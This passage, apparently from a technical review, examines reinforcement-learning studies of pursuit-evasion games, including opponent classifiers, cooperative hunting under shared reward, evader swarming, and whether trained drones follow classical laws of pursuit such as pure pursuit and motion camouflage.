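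More varied observations help identify an agent's reward, up to a point. The 2024 paper *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers two expert agents that share a reward but act under different dynamics, which for evaders could mean different top speeds. Under suitable conditions, their two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, but this requires knowing both policies exactly. The paper gives an example in which both experts are nearly optimal for an inferred reward that still leads to very poor results in a new environment. Trained evaders are at best nearly optimal, so the problem applies to them.

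### Guessing the opponent during a game

Some pursuit systems use a classifier during the game. Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025), in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, built one for two drones that chase a third through a simulated city. One pursuer flies above the buildings with a wide view, and the other flies at the evader's height and can intercept it. Neither knows where the evader started or is going, and buildings often hide it.

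The researchers began with a basic evader that followed a fixed policy, and trained a pursuing team, A, to catch it. They then trained a second evader to escape team A, and a second team, B, to catch that evader. They also trained a classifier to identify which evader the pursuers were facing, based on what the pursuers had observed so far. During a game, the pursuers used A's policy or B's depending on the classifier's latest guess. The table shows how often the pursuers won with a fixed policy and how often they won when they started with the same policy but could switch.

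| Starting policy | Evader | Wins without the classifier | Wins with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Basic | 80% | 80% |
| A | Trained | 3% | 28% |
| B | Basic | 10% | 18% |
| B | Trained | 60% | 45% |

The classifier raised the pursuers' win rate when they started with the wrong policy and lowered it in one of the two cases where they started with the right one. If both evaders are equally common, a team that starts with A wins 54 per cent of games with the classifier and 41.5 per cent without it. A team that starts with B wins 31.5 per cent with it and 35 per cent without it. Even when the classifier raises the pursuers' win rate from 3 to 28 per cent, the rate remains far below the 60 per cent they achieve by using B's policy throughout.

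The classifier had identified 98 per cent of evaders correctly in training, but in actual games it took some time to identify them correctly. Kalanther and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the pursuers never changed policy during a game. When the classifier's guesses made the pursuers switch policy, the resulting sequences of events were unlike any in its training data.

The same group tested this explanation in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, October 2026), using nine evaders and nine pursuing teams, each team trained against one of the evaders. They compared three ways of choosing a team's policy at every step. One classifier was trained on games in which the pursuers kept a single policy, and another on games in which its own predictions had controlled the pursuers.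 The third method was a selector trained by reinforcement learning to win, with no instruction to identify the evader.

Training the second classifier on its own games made it more accurate, and its accuracy generally rose as a game went on. The first classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps. But the selector achieved the highest return, 11.2 per cent above the better classifier and 19.8 per cent above the other. It often did not choose the policy trained against the evader it was facing, and late in the game it chose that policy about as often as random selection would, or less. Yet the nine policies were not all interchangeable, since when pursuers kept one policy from the start, the one trained against the evader in question won 32 per cent more on average than the others.

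A further test showed that the pursuers could do badly even after the evader was correctly identified. The researchers let a classifier control the pursuers for a set number of steps, then revealed the evader's identity and used the matching policy for the rest of the game. The later they revealed it, the worse the pursuers did, and after a long enough delay the pursuers did worse than the selector, which never received the evader's identity. Each policy had learned to play from ordinary starting positions and could be a poor choice in situations created by other policies.

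The selector's choices therefore don't reliably show which opponent it has recognised. If it chose the policy trained against the fourth evader, an observer who concluded that it had recognised that evader would often be wrong. Kalanther and colleagues also trained a policy to control the pursuers' movements directly, without a library of teams or a classifier. This policy reached about the same return as the selector, so good play against several kinds of evader does not require an explicit guess about which one is present. The selector did, however, need 60 per cent fewer training steps once the library existed.

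In *Safe Cooperative Decision-Making for Multi-UAV Pursuit–Evasion Games via Opponent Intent Inference*, Li, Feng and Zhang (2026) try to infer what an opponent is currently doing. Two drones chase two evader drones, which switch among four scripted modes: running away, hiding behind obstacles, making sudden turns to mislead, and attacking a pursuer. A network estimates the evaders' mode and where they are heading from 5 to 20 recent observations, which cover at most two seconds. The pursuers use these estimates to judge risk and to choose among pursuing, encircling, luring and disengaging.

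The whole system achieved a return about 5 to 7 per cent higher than the best of five rival methods and lost 22 to 25 per cent fewer pursuers. Those comparisons don't show how much the inference contributed, because the rivals differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also removed or replaced individual parts of the system and retrained each version with five seeds. Return is on a normalised scale, and violations are breaches of the safety limits.

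| Version | Return | Capture rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.8% |
| No model of intent | 0.76 | 0.82 | 2.4% |
| Intent as one continuous variable, without separate modes | 0.73 | 0.79 | 2.8% |
| Intent model kept, but a single-level decision policy | 0.74 | 0.80 | 3.4% |

The intent model clearly helped, but the two-level decision policy helped at least as much. The evaders followed the same fixed policy in training and testing, so these figures don't measure performance against opponents with other tactics.

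They also do not show that the system inferred intent correctly. The training objective rewards the intent model for predicting where the evaders go, but not for identifying their scripted mode. As evidence for the modes, Li and colleagues plot the network's internal representations, which form four clusters that match the scripts fairly well. A confusion matrix would have been more informative because it would show how often the network mistook hiding for running away. Swapping the names "deception" and "escape" throughout the program would not change how many evaders the pursuers catch. A label can be useful even if its name misdescribes the opponent, as long as it separates situations that call for different responses.

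### A test with unseen policies

A sound test of a classifier would start with many separately trained evaders. A researcher could train 20 that differ only in their random seeds, then play each one 100 times against each of the same five pursuing teams, giving 10,000 games. Training 20 evaders for as long as Sharma and colleagues did would take 50 million steps in total. This is feasible, since the library in the 2026 study by Kalanther's group took 340 million.

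To test whether a classifier can recognise the pursuing team, the researcher should train it on games by 16 evaders, test it on games by the other four, and repeat with different splits until every evader has been in the test set. Sharma and colleagues instead divided their data by game, so for each test game the training set included about 900 others by the same evader against the same team. The classifier could therefore succeed by memorising that evader's habits. If accuracy fell from 97 per cent to 45 per cent on unseen evaders, most of the original success would have come from memorising such habits.

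To test whether a classifier can recognise the evader's policy, the researcher should hold out a pursuing team rather than evader policies, because a classifier can't identify a policy that was missing from its training data. The classifier would train on games against four teams and then have to identify which of the 20 evaders was playing against the fifth, where guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

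To test whether a classifier detects strategy, a researcher needs evaders whose strategy is known. One approach is to write three rules, such as following a fixed ring, running from the nearest pursuer, and heading for the widest gap between pursuers. For each rule, the researcher trains eight networks from different seeds to imitate it, then checks on new observations that each network chooses the actions the rule prescribes. Each of the 24 networks plays 20 games against each of the five teams, for a total of 2,400 games. The classifier's training data must exclude all games from the networks used to test it.

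The confusion matrix below uses invented results to show why overall accuracy is not enough. Each row has 800 games.

| True rule | Classified as fixed ring | Classified as nearest pursuer | Classified as widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 760 | 20 | 20 |
| Nearest pursuer | 30 | 450 | 320 |
| Widest gap | 10 | 350 | 440 |

The classifier is right in 1,650 games, or 69 per cent, about twice the 33 per cent expected from guessing. But it has mainly learned to recognise the fixed ring. When an evader follows one of the other two rules and the classifier chooses between those two, it is right only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A researcher would therefore learn very little from it about whether an evader reacts to one pursuer or to the whole team.

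Games played by the same network resemble one another, so the researcher should calculate an accuracy for each of the 24 networks and estimate the uncertainty from the spread among them. If those accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of their average is about 3 points. Treating all 2,400 games as independent would give a standard error of less than 1 point. To see what accuracies chance alone can produce, the researcher can shuffle the three strategy labels among the networks, keeping the same label for all of a network's games, then retrain the classifier, and repeat this many times.

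Simple baselines help show what the classifier has learned. A logistic regression could use four numbers from each game: the mean radius, its standard deviation, the signed number of laps and the number of touches. If it reached 67 per cent, the heatmap and the neural network would have added almost nothing. Another baseline should receive only the starting positions. It ought to do no better than chance. If it did better, the classes would differ in how their games began, as the close-range matches did for Rucker and colleagues.

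Finally, the researcher should include evaders that follow none of the three rules. A classifier with only three labels will assign one of them to any evader, even one that zigzags at random. It needs a fourth label, "none of these", which it could assign, for example, when its confidence falls below a threshold chosen on the training networks. The researcher can then measure how often the classifier assigns this label to the unfamiliar evaders, and how often it wrongly assigns it to evaders that follow one of the three rules.

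## Changing the reward, the speed and the number of pursuers

Classifiers sort the play of trained policies but don't show why training produced those policies. To study that, researchers change one training condition, such as the reward, and compare the resulting agents. If a behaviour reliably appears under one reward but not another, with everything else the same, the change in reward caused the difference.

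The fullest experiment of this kind on pursuit is in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, by Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024). They asked when pursuers divide the work, with some chasing the evader and others blocking its path. Lions and chimpanzees hunt this way. Researchers have since reported it in birds, reptiles and fish too, although many biologists had taken it as a sign of advanced cognition.

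### Fifteen training conditions

In Tsutsui and colleagues' adaptation of the particle environment, one, two or three pursuers chase one evader for up to 30 seconds (300 steps) in a square without obstacles. The pursuers' acceleration is 120, 100 or 80 per cent of the evader's. Drag is proportional to velocity, so their top speed should be the same percentage of the evader's. When a pursuer touches the evader, only that pursuer gets a point under individual reward, while every pursuer gets one under shared reward. The evader loses a point when caught, and any player loses a point for leaving the square. The two reward schemes are identical for a lone pursuer, so there are 15 combinations of reward, speed and number of pursuers.

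Each agent has its own network and learns by a form of deep Q-learning. The network estimates the future reward of accelerating in each of 12 directions and of doing nothing. In test games, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike in MADDPG, no critic receives the other agents' observations and actions. The agents trained for a million games in each condition and then played 1,000 test games.

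A lone pursuer that was as fast as the evader, or faster, succeeded in 99 per cent of games, so partners could add very little. A lone slow pursuer rarely succeeded, and each extra pursuer raised the success rate. To judge whether the slow teams did more than add up their members' chances, Tsutsui and colleagues compared them with a simple prediction. If one pursuer succeeds with probability *H*, then *n* pursuers who act independently succeed with probability

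1 − (1 − *H*)ⁿ.

If *H* were 0.2, for example, two pursuers would succeed in 36 per cent of games and three in 49 per cent. The teams of two and three with shared reward succeeded much more often than predicted, as did the team of three with individual reward. The team of two with individual reward did not exceed the prediction.

Beating this prediction is only weak evidence of teamwork, because an evader fleeing from one pursuer may run into another by accident. Tsutsui and colleagues also counted a game as a success for the pursuers if the evader left the square, although the pursuers got no reward for this in training. The evader presumably leaves more often when several pursuers crowd it.

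Tsutsui and colleagues conclude that pursuers divide the work when hunting alone is hard and the pursuers share the reward. The evidence on difficulty is weaker than the evidence on sharing, because they analysed roles only in the slow teams. They note that fast pursuers ended games so quickly that the heatmaps mostly reflected the starting positions. Those heatmaps could not have shown a division of roles even if there was one.

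### Inferring roles from heatmaps and actions

To identify roles, Tsutsui and colleagues made an occupancy heatmap for each agent on a 40×40 grid and correlated each pursuer's 1,600 cell counts with the evader's. The correlation should be higher for a pursuer that follows the evader than for one that waits in a particular place.

| Slow team | Reward | Pursuer 1 | Pursuer 2 | Pursuer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
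| One | Its own | 0.95 | | |
| Two | Individual | 0.83 | 0.78 | |
| Two | Shared | 0.65 | 0.01 | |
| Three | Individual | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Three | Shared | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

In the teams of two, both pursuers with individual reward covered much the same ground as the evader. With shared reward, only one did, and the other spent its time in a few small areas. The results for teams of three are less clear. The paper counts all three pursuers with individual reward as chasers, although their correlations are lower than those of every chaser in the smaller teams, and it sets no threshold. The p-values do not help to set one, because even a correlation of 0.08 would give a p-value of about 0.001 if the 1,600 cells were independent, and neighbouring cells are not.

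A correlation between heatmaps also doesn't measure timing. If an evader ran around a circular track and a pursuer always stayed on the opposite side, their maps would match perfectly although they never met. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore also looked at the pursuers' actions. They took the situations that each pursuer faced in its team's games and worked out what the network trained to hunt alone would have done in them.

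The concordance rate is the share of those situations in which the two networks choose the same one of the 13 actions. It treats a difference of 30 degrees as just as wrong as a difference of 180. The circular correlation takes account of how close two directions are, but leaves out doing nothing. Its usual formula is

*r* = Σ sin(αᵢ − ᾱ) sin(βᵢ − β̄) / √(Σ sin²(αᵢ − ᾱ) · Σ sin²(βᵢ − β̄)),

where αᵢ and βᵢ are the directions that the two networks choose in situation *i*, and ᾱ and β̄ are their mean directions. A pursuer that always steered 30 degrees to the left of the lone hunter's choice would have a concordance rate of zero and a circular correlation of 1. So would one that always steered the opposite way, which makes the circular correlation risky to use alone. In practice the two measures agreed, and Tsutsui and colleagues report that pursuers whose heatmaps resembled the evader's also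 tended to act more like the lone hunter.

A third measure compares how far each pursuer travelled during a hunt with how far its partners did. A value above 1 suggests a chaser and a value below 1 suggests a blocker. The values clustered around 1 with individual reward but separated with shared reward. The separation was clearest in the team of two, although the two pursuers' ranges still overlapped a little. Each pursuer therefore seems to have had a usual role, but the two may have swapped roles in some games, which a heatmap combining 1,000 games would not show.

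### Did sharing the reward cause the roles?

A pursuer that waits near an edge can earn an individual reward only if the evader comes within its reach. With shared reward, it also earns a point when its presence helps a partner make the catch, so training may favour positions that are useful only to the team.

But a pursuer that does nothing also receives the shared reward, and it would have a concentrated heatmap and a short travel distance, just like a blocker. The success rates suggest that the blockers are not idle. Two pursuers with shared reward did much better than two independent hunters should, which would be surprising if one pursuer were doing nothing. In the team of three with shared reward, blockers tended to make more of the catches than the chaser, though in the team of two the chaser made more. A direct test would be to replace the blocker with a disc that stands still where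 the blocker spends most of its time, and measure how many captures the team loses.

A more serious weakness is that each condition apparently produced only one trained team. The paper's ten random seeds determine the starting positions of the test games, so the tiny error bars show how steadily each team played, not how reliably shared reward produces a team that divides the work. All the networks also began from the same initial weights, which removes one source of difference between conditions, but other weights might have led to different results.

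The pattern did appear twice, since both slow teams with shared reward divided their roles and neither team with individual reward did. If the reward made no difference and each team had an even chance of dividing the work, this would happen once in 16 times. That is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than the paper's p-values. With ten training runs per condition, each counted as a single result, if nine teams divided the work in one condition and only one did in the other, the probability of that split would be about 0.001 if the reward made no difference.

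The team of three succeeded about as often with individual reward as with shared reward. Tsutsui and colleagues found that its pursuers sometimes used the edges of the square and each other's movements to block the evader's path, even though they gained nothing from a partner's catch. When a reviewer asked whether this was cooperation, Tsutsui and colleagues called it a more limited form of cooperation and compared it to groupers and moray eels, which hunt together without sharing a catch. Shared reward may have been necessary for stable roles, but some blocking arose without it.

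### Games against people

The evader learned alongside its pursuers, so each team faced a different evader. The differences in the heatmaps might come partly from differences between the evaders. Games with human evaders help with this problem because the same people played against every team.

Ten men aged 22 to 25 steered the evader with a joystick. After some practice, each played 50 games against each of the five slow teams. Tsutsui and colleagues found that larger teams again caught the evader more often and more quickly. The people escaped less often than the trained evader had. As before, the pursuers' heatmaps were similar to one another with individual reward and different with shared reward. The roles are therefore part of the pursuers' policies and do not depend on the particular evader they trained with.

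The lone pursuer did less well and sometimes stopped moving in the upper right corner of the square. Tsutsui and colleagues attribute such odd behaviour to unfamiliar situations, and in their plots of the networks' activity, games against people do appear separately from games against the trained evader. The teams faced unfamiliar situations too but rarely froze, perhaps because one pursuer's movement soon changes what its partner observes.

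### Identical bodies, different policies

It is unclear whether a second training run would produce the same roles. The Army laboratory's experiments provide some evidence on how much trained pursuers differ within a team and between training runs.

Fernandez and colleagues found that a team of three physically identical pursuers did worse when copies of one member's network controlled all three. This held for each of the three networks in both models they tested. The copied teams also differed in their number of touches per game, and Fernandez and colleagues inferred that each pursuer had learned a different strategy.

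The statistics support only the weaker conclusion that the three policies differ. The touch counts don't show what any of them does. The comparison used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 games per team, a gap of about 9 percentage points is enough for a p-value of 0.001. Two pursuers with the same strategy could easily differ by that much if one of them turned a little more sharply.

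The drop in performance with three copies of a single pursuer may not mean that the team needs separate policies. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) examines when agents with separate policies outperform the best possible team that shares one. The three copies are not that team, because the network never trained with copies of itself. It may have learned to rely on a partner that approaches from the far side, which none of the copies does.

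*Collective learning and manifold behaviors in predator groups* (2026) suggests that such mismatches can harm a group's performance. Its simulated predators began without any skill and came to differ in how they controlled their speed, explored and turned. Several of these styles brought an individual about the same amount of energy. But when the researchers replaced some members of a group with equally competent predators from other groups, the group's total intake fell sharply. The replacements were not copies of anyone in the group, so such a loss can occur without a lack of variety. Fernandez and colleagues could test whether unfamiliarity or a lack of variety explains their own result by putting two pursuers from one model together with one from the other. If that team did as badly as the teams of copies, familiarity would matter more than variety.

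### Flocking and swirling

In *Predator–prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, Li, Li and Zhao (2023) changed the evaders' training conditions instead. Three pursuers chased ten evaders in a square whose opposite edges join, so that an agent leaving on the right reappears on the left. A pursuer gained a point for touching an evader, and the evader lost one. No part of the reward was based on neighbours or direction, though all agents received a small penalty for accelerating and turning. The evaders shared one network and the pursuers another.

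Li and colleagues measured grouping by sparsity and alignment. Sparsity is an evader's average distance from the nearest other evader, as a percentage of the largest distance possible in the square. Alignment is |cos(φ/2)|, where φ is the angle between the headings of an evader and its nearest neighbour. It is 1 when they head in the same direction, 0 when they head in opposite directions, and 2/π, or about 0.64, on average for random headings.

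| Training condition | Sparsity | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 0.65 |
| Three pursuers, equal top speeds | 19% | 0.82 |
| Pursuers faster, by 5 to 3 | 18% | 0.85 |
| Evaders faster, by 5 to 3 | 17% | |
| Agents perceive others only within a third of the largest distance | 20.5% | 0.75 |
| No pursuers | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Ten evaders scattered at random would have a sparsity of about 23 per cent, so the evaders began with roughly random spacing and drew only slightly closer together. Alignment changed more, although 0.82 still corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between neighbours. These figures are averages over whole games. Once groups had formed within a game, sparsity fell to about 15 per cent and alignment reached 0.96, or about 33 degrees.

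The condition without pursuers is the most useful one, because those evaders were also penalized for moving and shared a network, but did not group. Neither the penalty nor the shared network is therefore enough by itself to produce grouping. Li and colleagues also removed the pursuers after training, and the evaders still aligned their movements with one another. This is evidence against the idea that they only appeared to flock because they were all running from the same pursuer.

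The purpose of the flocking is less clear. Li and colleagues describe it as a strategy for avoiding pursuers, but they also suggest that it is largely a passive result of pursuers squeezing the evaders together. If it is a strategy for avoiding pursuers, an evader in a group should be touched less often than one on its own. The paper includes snapshots of pursuers giving up on a group, scattering it and catching evaders at its edge. These fit that explanation, but the paper does not compare how often grouped and lone evaders are touched.

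A reward for survival was not enough to make the evaders swirl. They swirled when Li and colleagues put walls around the square, deducted 0.1 points from evaders that touched a wall, and used scripted pursuers that headed for the nearest evader. Without the penalty, the evaders gathered along the walls and did not swirl. This supports the earlier suggestion that a boundary penalty helped make Sharma and colleagues' evader circle.

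The limits on turning probably matter as well. An evader can turn by at most 0.5 radians per second, and its top speed is 0.3 or 0.5 metres per second depending on the experiment. The tightest circle it can run at full speed (its speed divided by its turning rate) therefore has a radius of 0.6 or 1 metre, and the walls are only 1 metre from the centre. To keep up its speed and stay off the walls, an evader can do little except keep turning the same way. These evaders therefore had few alternatives to swirling, though it may also be, as Li and colleagues suggest, the best tactic for evaders that must stay in one place.

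### Do the pursuers follow a simple rule about distance?

Comparing rewards can explain why a behaviour arises, but not how a particular network produces it. In Tsutsui and colleagues' two-pursuer game, the blocker might head for a fixed spot in the square, or choose a spot based on where its partner and the evader are. Shared reward could favour either method.

Tsutsui and colleagues conclude that a fairly simple mapping from states to actions, related to distance, is enough for the pursuers. The policy is a mapping from states to actions by design, since the network has no memory and receives only the current positions and velocities. Whether the mapping is simple and whether it depends on distance remain open questions. The policy's planning horizon was short. With a discount factor of 0.9, a capture three seconds away was worth only about 4 per cent of an immediate one, so training gave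 the pursuers little reason to prepare a long ambush.

The first evidence about distance comes from the network's last hidden layers, which contain 32 numbers for estimating how good a situation is and 32 for comparing actions. Tsutsui and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map, and coloured each dot by the two pursuers' distances from the evader. The colours separated clearly with shared reward but not with individual reward. The evader's map was organised more by its own position in the square, which would make sense for an agent that loses a point at the edge.

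A reviewer objected that "only correlations have been shown" and that a causal claim would require intervening in the network. Tsutsui and colleagues agreed and changed "mediated by" to "related to". Another reviewer pointed out that the weights could contain an implicit model of the other agents. The researchers accepted that this is hard to rule out and now claim only that the pursuers have no explicit mechanism comparable to a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others.

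One of their additional tests weakens the evidence further. They wrote rules for two pursuers and trained small networks to imitate those rules. In one type of network, every number in the hidden layer was a weighted sum of the inputs. Such a sum can't compute the partner's distance from the evader, which involves squares and a square root, and the inputs didn't include that distance. But the colours on this network's map also separated to some extent, and the map looked much like that of a more flexible network. This is probably because similar positions give similar sums and also have similar distances. Coloured clusters can therefore appear in a layer that never computes the distance.

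The contrast between shared and individual reward still needs explaining. It could come from the networks themselves or from the games they play, since two pursuers that chase side by side meet different situations from a chaser and a blocker. Feeding both networks the same situations would show which. A later section covers studies that read or alter a network's activity more directly.

The other evidence comes from pursuers that follow written rules. Each first checks whether it or its partner is closer to the evader. If the partner is closer, it then checks whether a distance is below 0.4. Depending on the answers, the first pursuer chases, takes a shortcut or approaches directly, and the second chases or waits in ambush. Tsutsui and colleagues report that these pursuers succeeded in 74.4 per cent of games against the evader trained with the shared-reward team. Their heatmaps correlated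 with the evader's at 0.60 and 0.20, compared with 0.65 and 0.01 for the trained pair.

So a short program can reproduce the division of roles. But the program uses distance only to choose among its rules, which also depend on absolute positions, angles and the edges of the square. The programmers gave the two pursuers different roles from the start and took the ambush points from the trained agents' behaviour. Even the more flexible of the imitating networks matched the rules' actions only 65 per cent of the time for one pursuer and 68 per cent for the other, so the rules are not especially simple for a small network to learn. Similar heatmaps do not show that the trained network uses similar rules. The concordance rate would be a better test because it could measure how often the rules give the same action as the trained pursuer in the same situation.

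### Moving a teammate in a pursuer's observation

Asher and colleagues at the Army laboratory had introduced a more direct method in 2019, which changes what a pursuer observes and leaves the game itself alone. Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher (2024), in *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination*, describe it in full. They applied it to three pursuers and an evader trained with MADDPG:

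1. Record ordinary games, and collect the horizontal and vertical separations between all pairs of agents at every step.
2. Choose five shifts from these separations, at the 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 quantiles. The middle one is equivalent to no shift.
3. At each step, add a shift to one teammate's position in the pursuer's observation, horizontally, vertically or both. Two teammates, five shifts and three directions give 30 altered observations.
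4. Discard any that place the teammate outside the arena.
5. Feed the rest to the pursuer's network, and compare the resulting velocity with the original one.

The percentage change in one component of the velocity is 100(*v* − *v*′)/*v*, where *v* is the original value and *v*′ is the value after the shift. Zaroukian and colleagues average this change over the two components, remove outliers, and take the median over all steps and games. A large value means that the pursuer's action depends on where it perceives its teammate to be. This is causal evidence about the network, which the study of shared reward does not provide. The same method could show whether a blocker responds to its partner.

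The arithmetic can hide real reactions, though. Suppose a pursuer's velocity changes from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.6) after the shift. The pursuer has turned by 27 degrees, but the two components change by −50 and +50 per cent, which average to zero. Changes in opposite directions at different steps can also cancel in the median. Very small original velocities produce very large percentages, so the method has to remove outliers. Measuring the angle between the two velocities, or the length of their difference, would avoid most of these problems.

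Zaroukian and colleagues also compare influence within a pair by dividing one pursuer's total change by the other's. The ratio can be 2 when one pursuer reacts strongly and the other moderately, or when both barely react. A reaction is also not necessarily coordination. The pursuers' discs bump into each other in this environment, so a pursuer that only steered around its teammates would also respond to a shift.

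The report leaves open how its measure relates to others. Barton and colleagues analyzed recorded movements and found little more influence among trained pursuers than among scripted Chasers. Both kinds of result could be right, because a network may respond strongly when an experimenter moves a teammate to a place that teammates seldom reach in ordinary games.

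## Measuring learned play against known laws of pursuit

Biologists and missile engineers describe pursuit with laws, short formulas that relate a pursuer's heading to its target's position or movement. Researchers need only recorded positions and velocities to check whether a trained agent follows such a law. If a law fits, it summarises the play of a network with thousands of weights.

### Three laws

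On a plane, the laws of pursuit can be stated with three angles. Let α be the direction from pursuer to evader, measured from a fixed direction such as east, and let θ be the pursuer's heading, measured the same way. The bearing φ = α − θ is the angle between the pursuer's heading and the direction to the evader.

| Law | What the pursuer does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | Heads straight for the evader | φ = 0 |
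| Constant bearing | Keeps the evader at a fixed angle from its heading | φ does not change |
| Constant absolute target direction | Keeps the line to the evader pointing the same way | α does not change |

The scripted Chasers described earlier follow pure pursuit. The Interceptors use the formula sin φ = (*v*ᴇ / *v*ᴘ) sin β, which gives the constant bearing φ that meets an evader holding its course. Here β is the angle between the evader's heading and the line joining the players. At this bearing, both players move across the line at the same speed, so the line gets shorter without rotating. *Echolocating Bats Use a Nearly Time-Optimal Strategy to Intercept Prey* (Ghose, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2006) proves that no other path reaches a straight-moving target sooner.

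Under constant absolute target direction, the pursuer matches the evader's speed across the line between them at every moment, even when the evader turns. Since α = θ + φ is constant, any change in the pursuer's heading comes with an equal and opposite change in bearing. Engineers call this parallel navigation, and biologists call it a form of motion camouflage because the evader always sees the pursuer in the same direction, like a distant object.

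If the evader runs straight and both speeds are constant, β stays the same, so φ can too. A single path then obeys both of the last two laws.

### A measure for the third law

Justh and Krishnaprasad (2005), in *Steering laws for motion camouflage*, measure how closely a chase fits constant absolute target direction. Let **r** be the vector between the players and **ṙ** its rate of change, which is their relative velocity. The measure is

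Γ = (d|**r**|/d*t*) / |**ṙ**|,

the rate at which the distance changes divided by the relative speed.

The relative velocity has two parts at right angles. The part along the line is d|**r**|/d*t*, and the part across it is *w* = |**r**| dα/d*t*, which rotates the line. By Pythagoras, |**ṙ**|² = (d|**r**|/d*t*)² + *w*². Dividing by |**ṙ**|² gives

Γ² + *w*²/|**ṙ**|² = 1.

Γ is therefore −1 only when *w* is zero and the gap is shrinking. It is +1 when the gap grows without rotation, and 0 when the line rotates but keeps its length. The quantity 1 − Γ² measures how far a chase departs from the law.

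Suppose a pursuer moving at 5 metres per second starts 10 metres west of an evader running north at 3 metres per second. Under pure pursuit, the pursuer initially heads east. The gap shrinks at 5 metres per second and the relative speed is √(5² + 3²) = 5.83, so Γ = −5/5.83 = −0.86. To intercept the evader, the pursuer needs sin φ = 3/5, a heading 37 degrees north of east. It then moves east at 4 metres per second and matches the evader's northward speed of 3, so the gap shrinks at 4 metres per second and Γ = −1. Interception takes 2.5 seconds and pure pursuit takes 3.1, although pure pursuit closes the gap faster at first.

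Suppose the evader turns and runs directly away along the line. A pursuer that keeps its bearing of 37 degrees closes the gap at only 1 metre per second while moving across the line at 3.

| Law | Γ while the evader crosses | Γ just after it turns directly away |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | −0.86 | −1 |
| Constant bearing of 37 degrees | −1 | −0.32 |
| Constant absolute target direction | −1 | −1 |

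We can distinguish all three laws only by using both situations. Even if the evader never turned, a pure pursuer would gradually fall in behind it and Γ would approach −1, so a value near −1 late in a chase is weak evidence against pure pursuit.

### A drone trained to hunt insects

*Hunt like a Dragonfly and Strike like a Drone* (Vos, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied this measure to a learned pursuer. Vos trained a simulated quadcopter and a simulated insect against each other to see whether natural predator behaviour would emerge. The drone was faster but less agile, and had ten seconds to come within 5 centimetres of the insect in a space without walls. Its network received noisy, slightly delayed measurements of the direction to the insect and of how fast that direction was changing, but no measurement of distance.

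Besides Γ, Vos used a score for pure pursuit, the cosine of the angle between an agent's velocity and the line to its opponent. The score is 1 when the agent heads straight for its opponent and −1 when it heads directly away. The drone gained points for a capture and lost them for distance and time. Its reward included neither Γ nor the pure pursuit score.

The drone caught the trained insect in 55 per cent of games. It also caught 92 of 100 moths whose flights Vos replayed from recordings. In the games the drone won, its pure-pursuit score stayed close to 1 and Γ was mostly close to −1, as it was in 112 successful hunts by real dragonflies. The trained insect's score was about −0.6, so it typically fled at about 53 degrees from the direction directly away from the drone.

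Vos concluded that the drone mainly used pure pursuit, with motion camouflage "to some degree". Its values of Γ resembled a dragonfly's. But dragonflies often attack prey that has not noticed them, and they can follow a predictive course, whereas the drone reacted to an insect that usually knew where the drone was. In this respect Vos found the drone closer to blowflies.

The drone's speed makes these conclusions less certain. Suppose a pursuer is *k* times as fast as its evader. If it follows pure pursuit exactly, Γ can never be above −√(1 − 1/*k*²), whatever the evader does. If it instead follows constant absolute target direction exactly, its pure-pursuit score can't fall below √(1 − 1/*k*²). Vos's drone was on average 5.2 times as fast as the trained insect, which makes these limits −0.98 and 0.98. Either law would produce nearly perfect scores on both measures, so the scores can't show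 which one the drone followed.

A better test would compare the two players' speeds perpendicular to the line between them. If the insect moves sideways at 1 metre per second, a pure pursuer has no sideways speed, while a pursuer that keeps the line from rotating moves sideways at the same speed as the insect. Plotting the drone's sideways speed against the insect's at many moments would give a slope of about 0 for the first law and about 1 for the second. This test works at any speed ratio, although noise matters more when the drone is much faster, because the two laws' headings then differ by only a few degrees.

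Selecting only games that end in capture also favours a good fit, since a pursuer must close the gap to make a capture. Over all games, including failures, Γ averaged −0.35 against the trained insect and −0.49 against the recorded moths. These averages probably include many steps after a miss, when the drone had overshot and was turning back.

Vos tried to encourage motion camouflage in another version of the game. Whenever Γ fell to −0.9 or below, the insect received an outdated position for the drone and no information about its relative motion. This should have rewarded a drone that kept its line to the insect from rotating, but Vos found no important change in behaviour, possibly because the drone could have gained the advantage without learning anything new. A pure pursuer more than about 2.3 times as fast as the insect already keeps Γ below −0.9.

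It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from training the two agents together. The drone began as a copy of a controller that had already learned to approach targets flying in straight lines. Vos plotted the two scores over time only for the finished drone, so the direct approach may have been there from the start.

Researchers also compare the performance of learned controllers with that of controllers that follow the laws. Vos's scripted version of proportional navigation, a missile-guidance law, caught only 19 per cent of the recorded moths. Vos attributed this to the script's failure to account for how the drone responds to commands, so the result is weak evidence about the law itself. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by giving the learned controller, proportional navigation and pure pursuit the same perception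 system, and by tuning each law for its interception rate. Even a fair comparison ranks the controllers without showing which law the learned one resembles.

### A sheep with an analytical solution

In some games, researchers can compare learned play with a calculated winning strategy. In *Pursuit and Evasion Strategy of a Differential Game*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a sheep that starts inside a circular field and tries to reach the edge before a dog gets there. Only the sheep learns. The dog runs around the edge and always takes the shorter way towards the sheep's direction. Both can turn instantly, and the sheep may never move closer to the centre.

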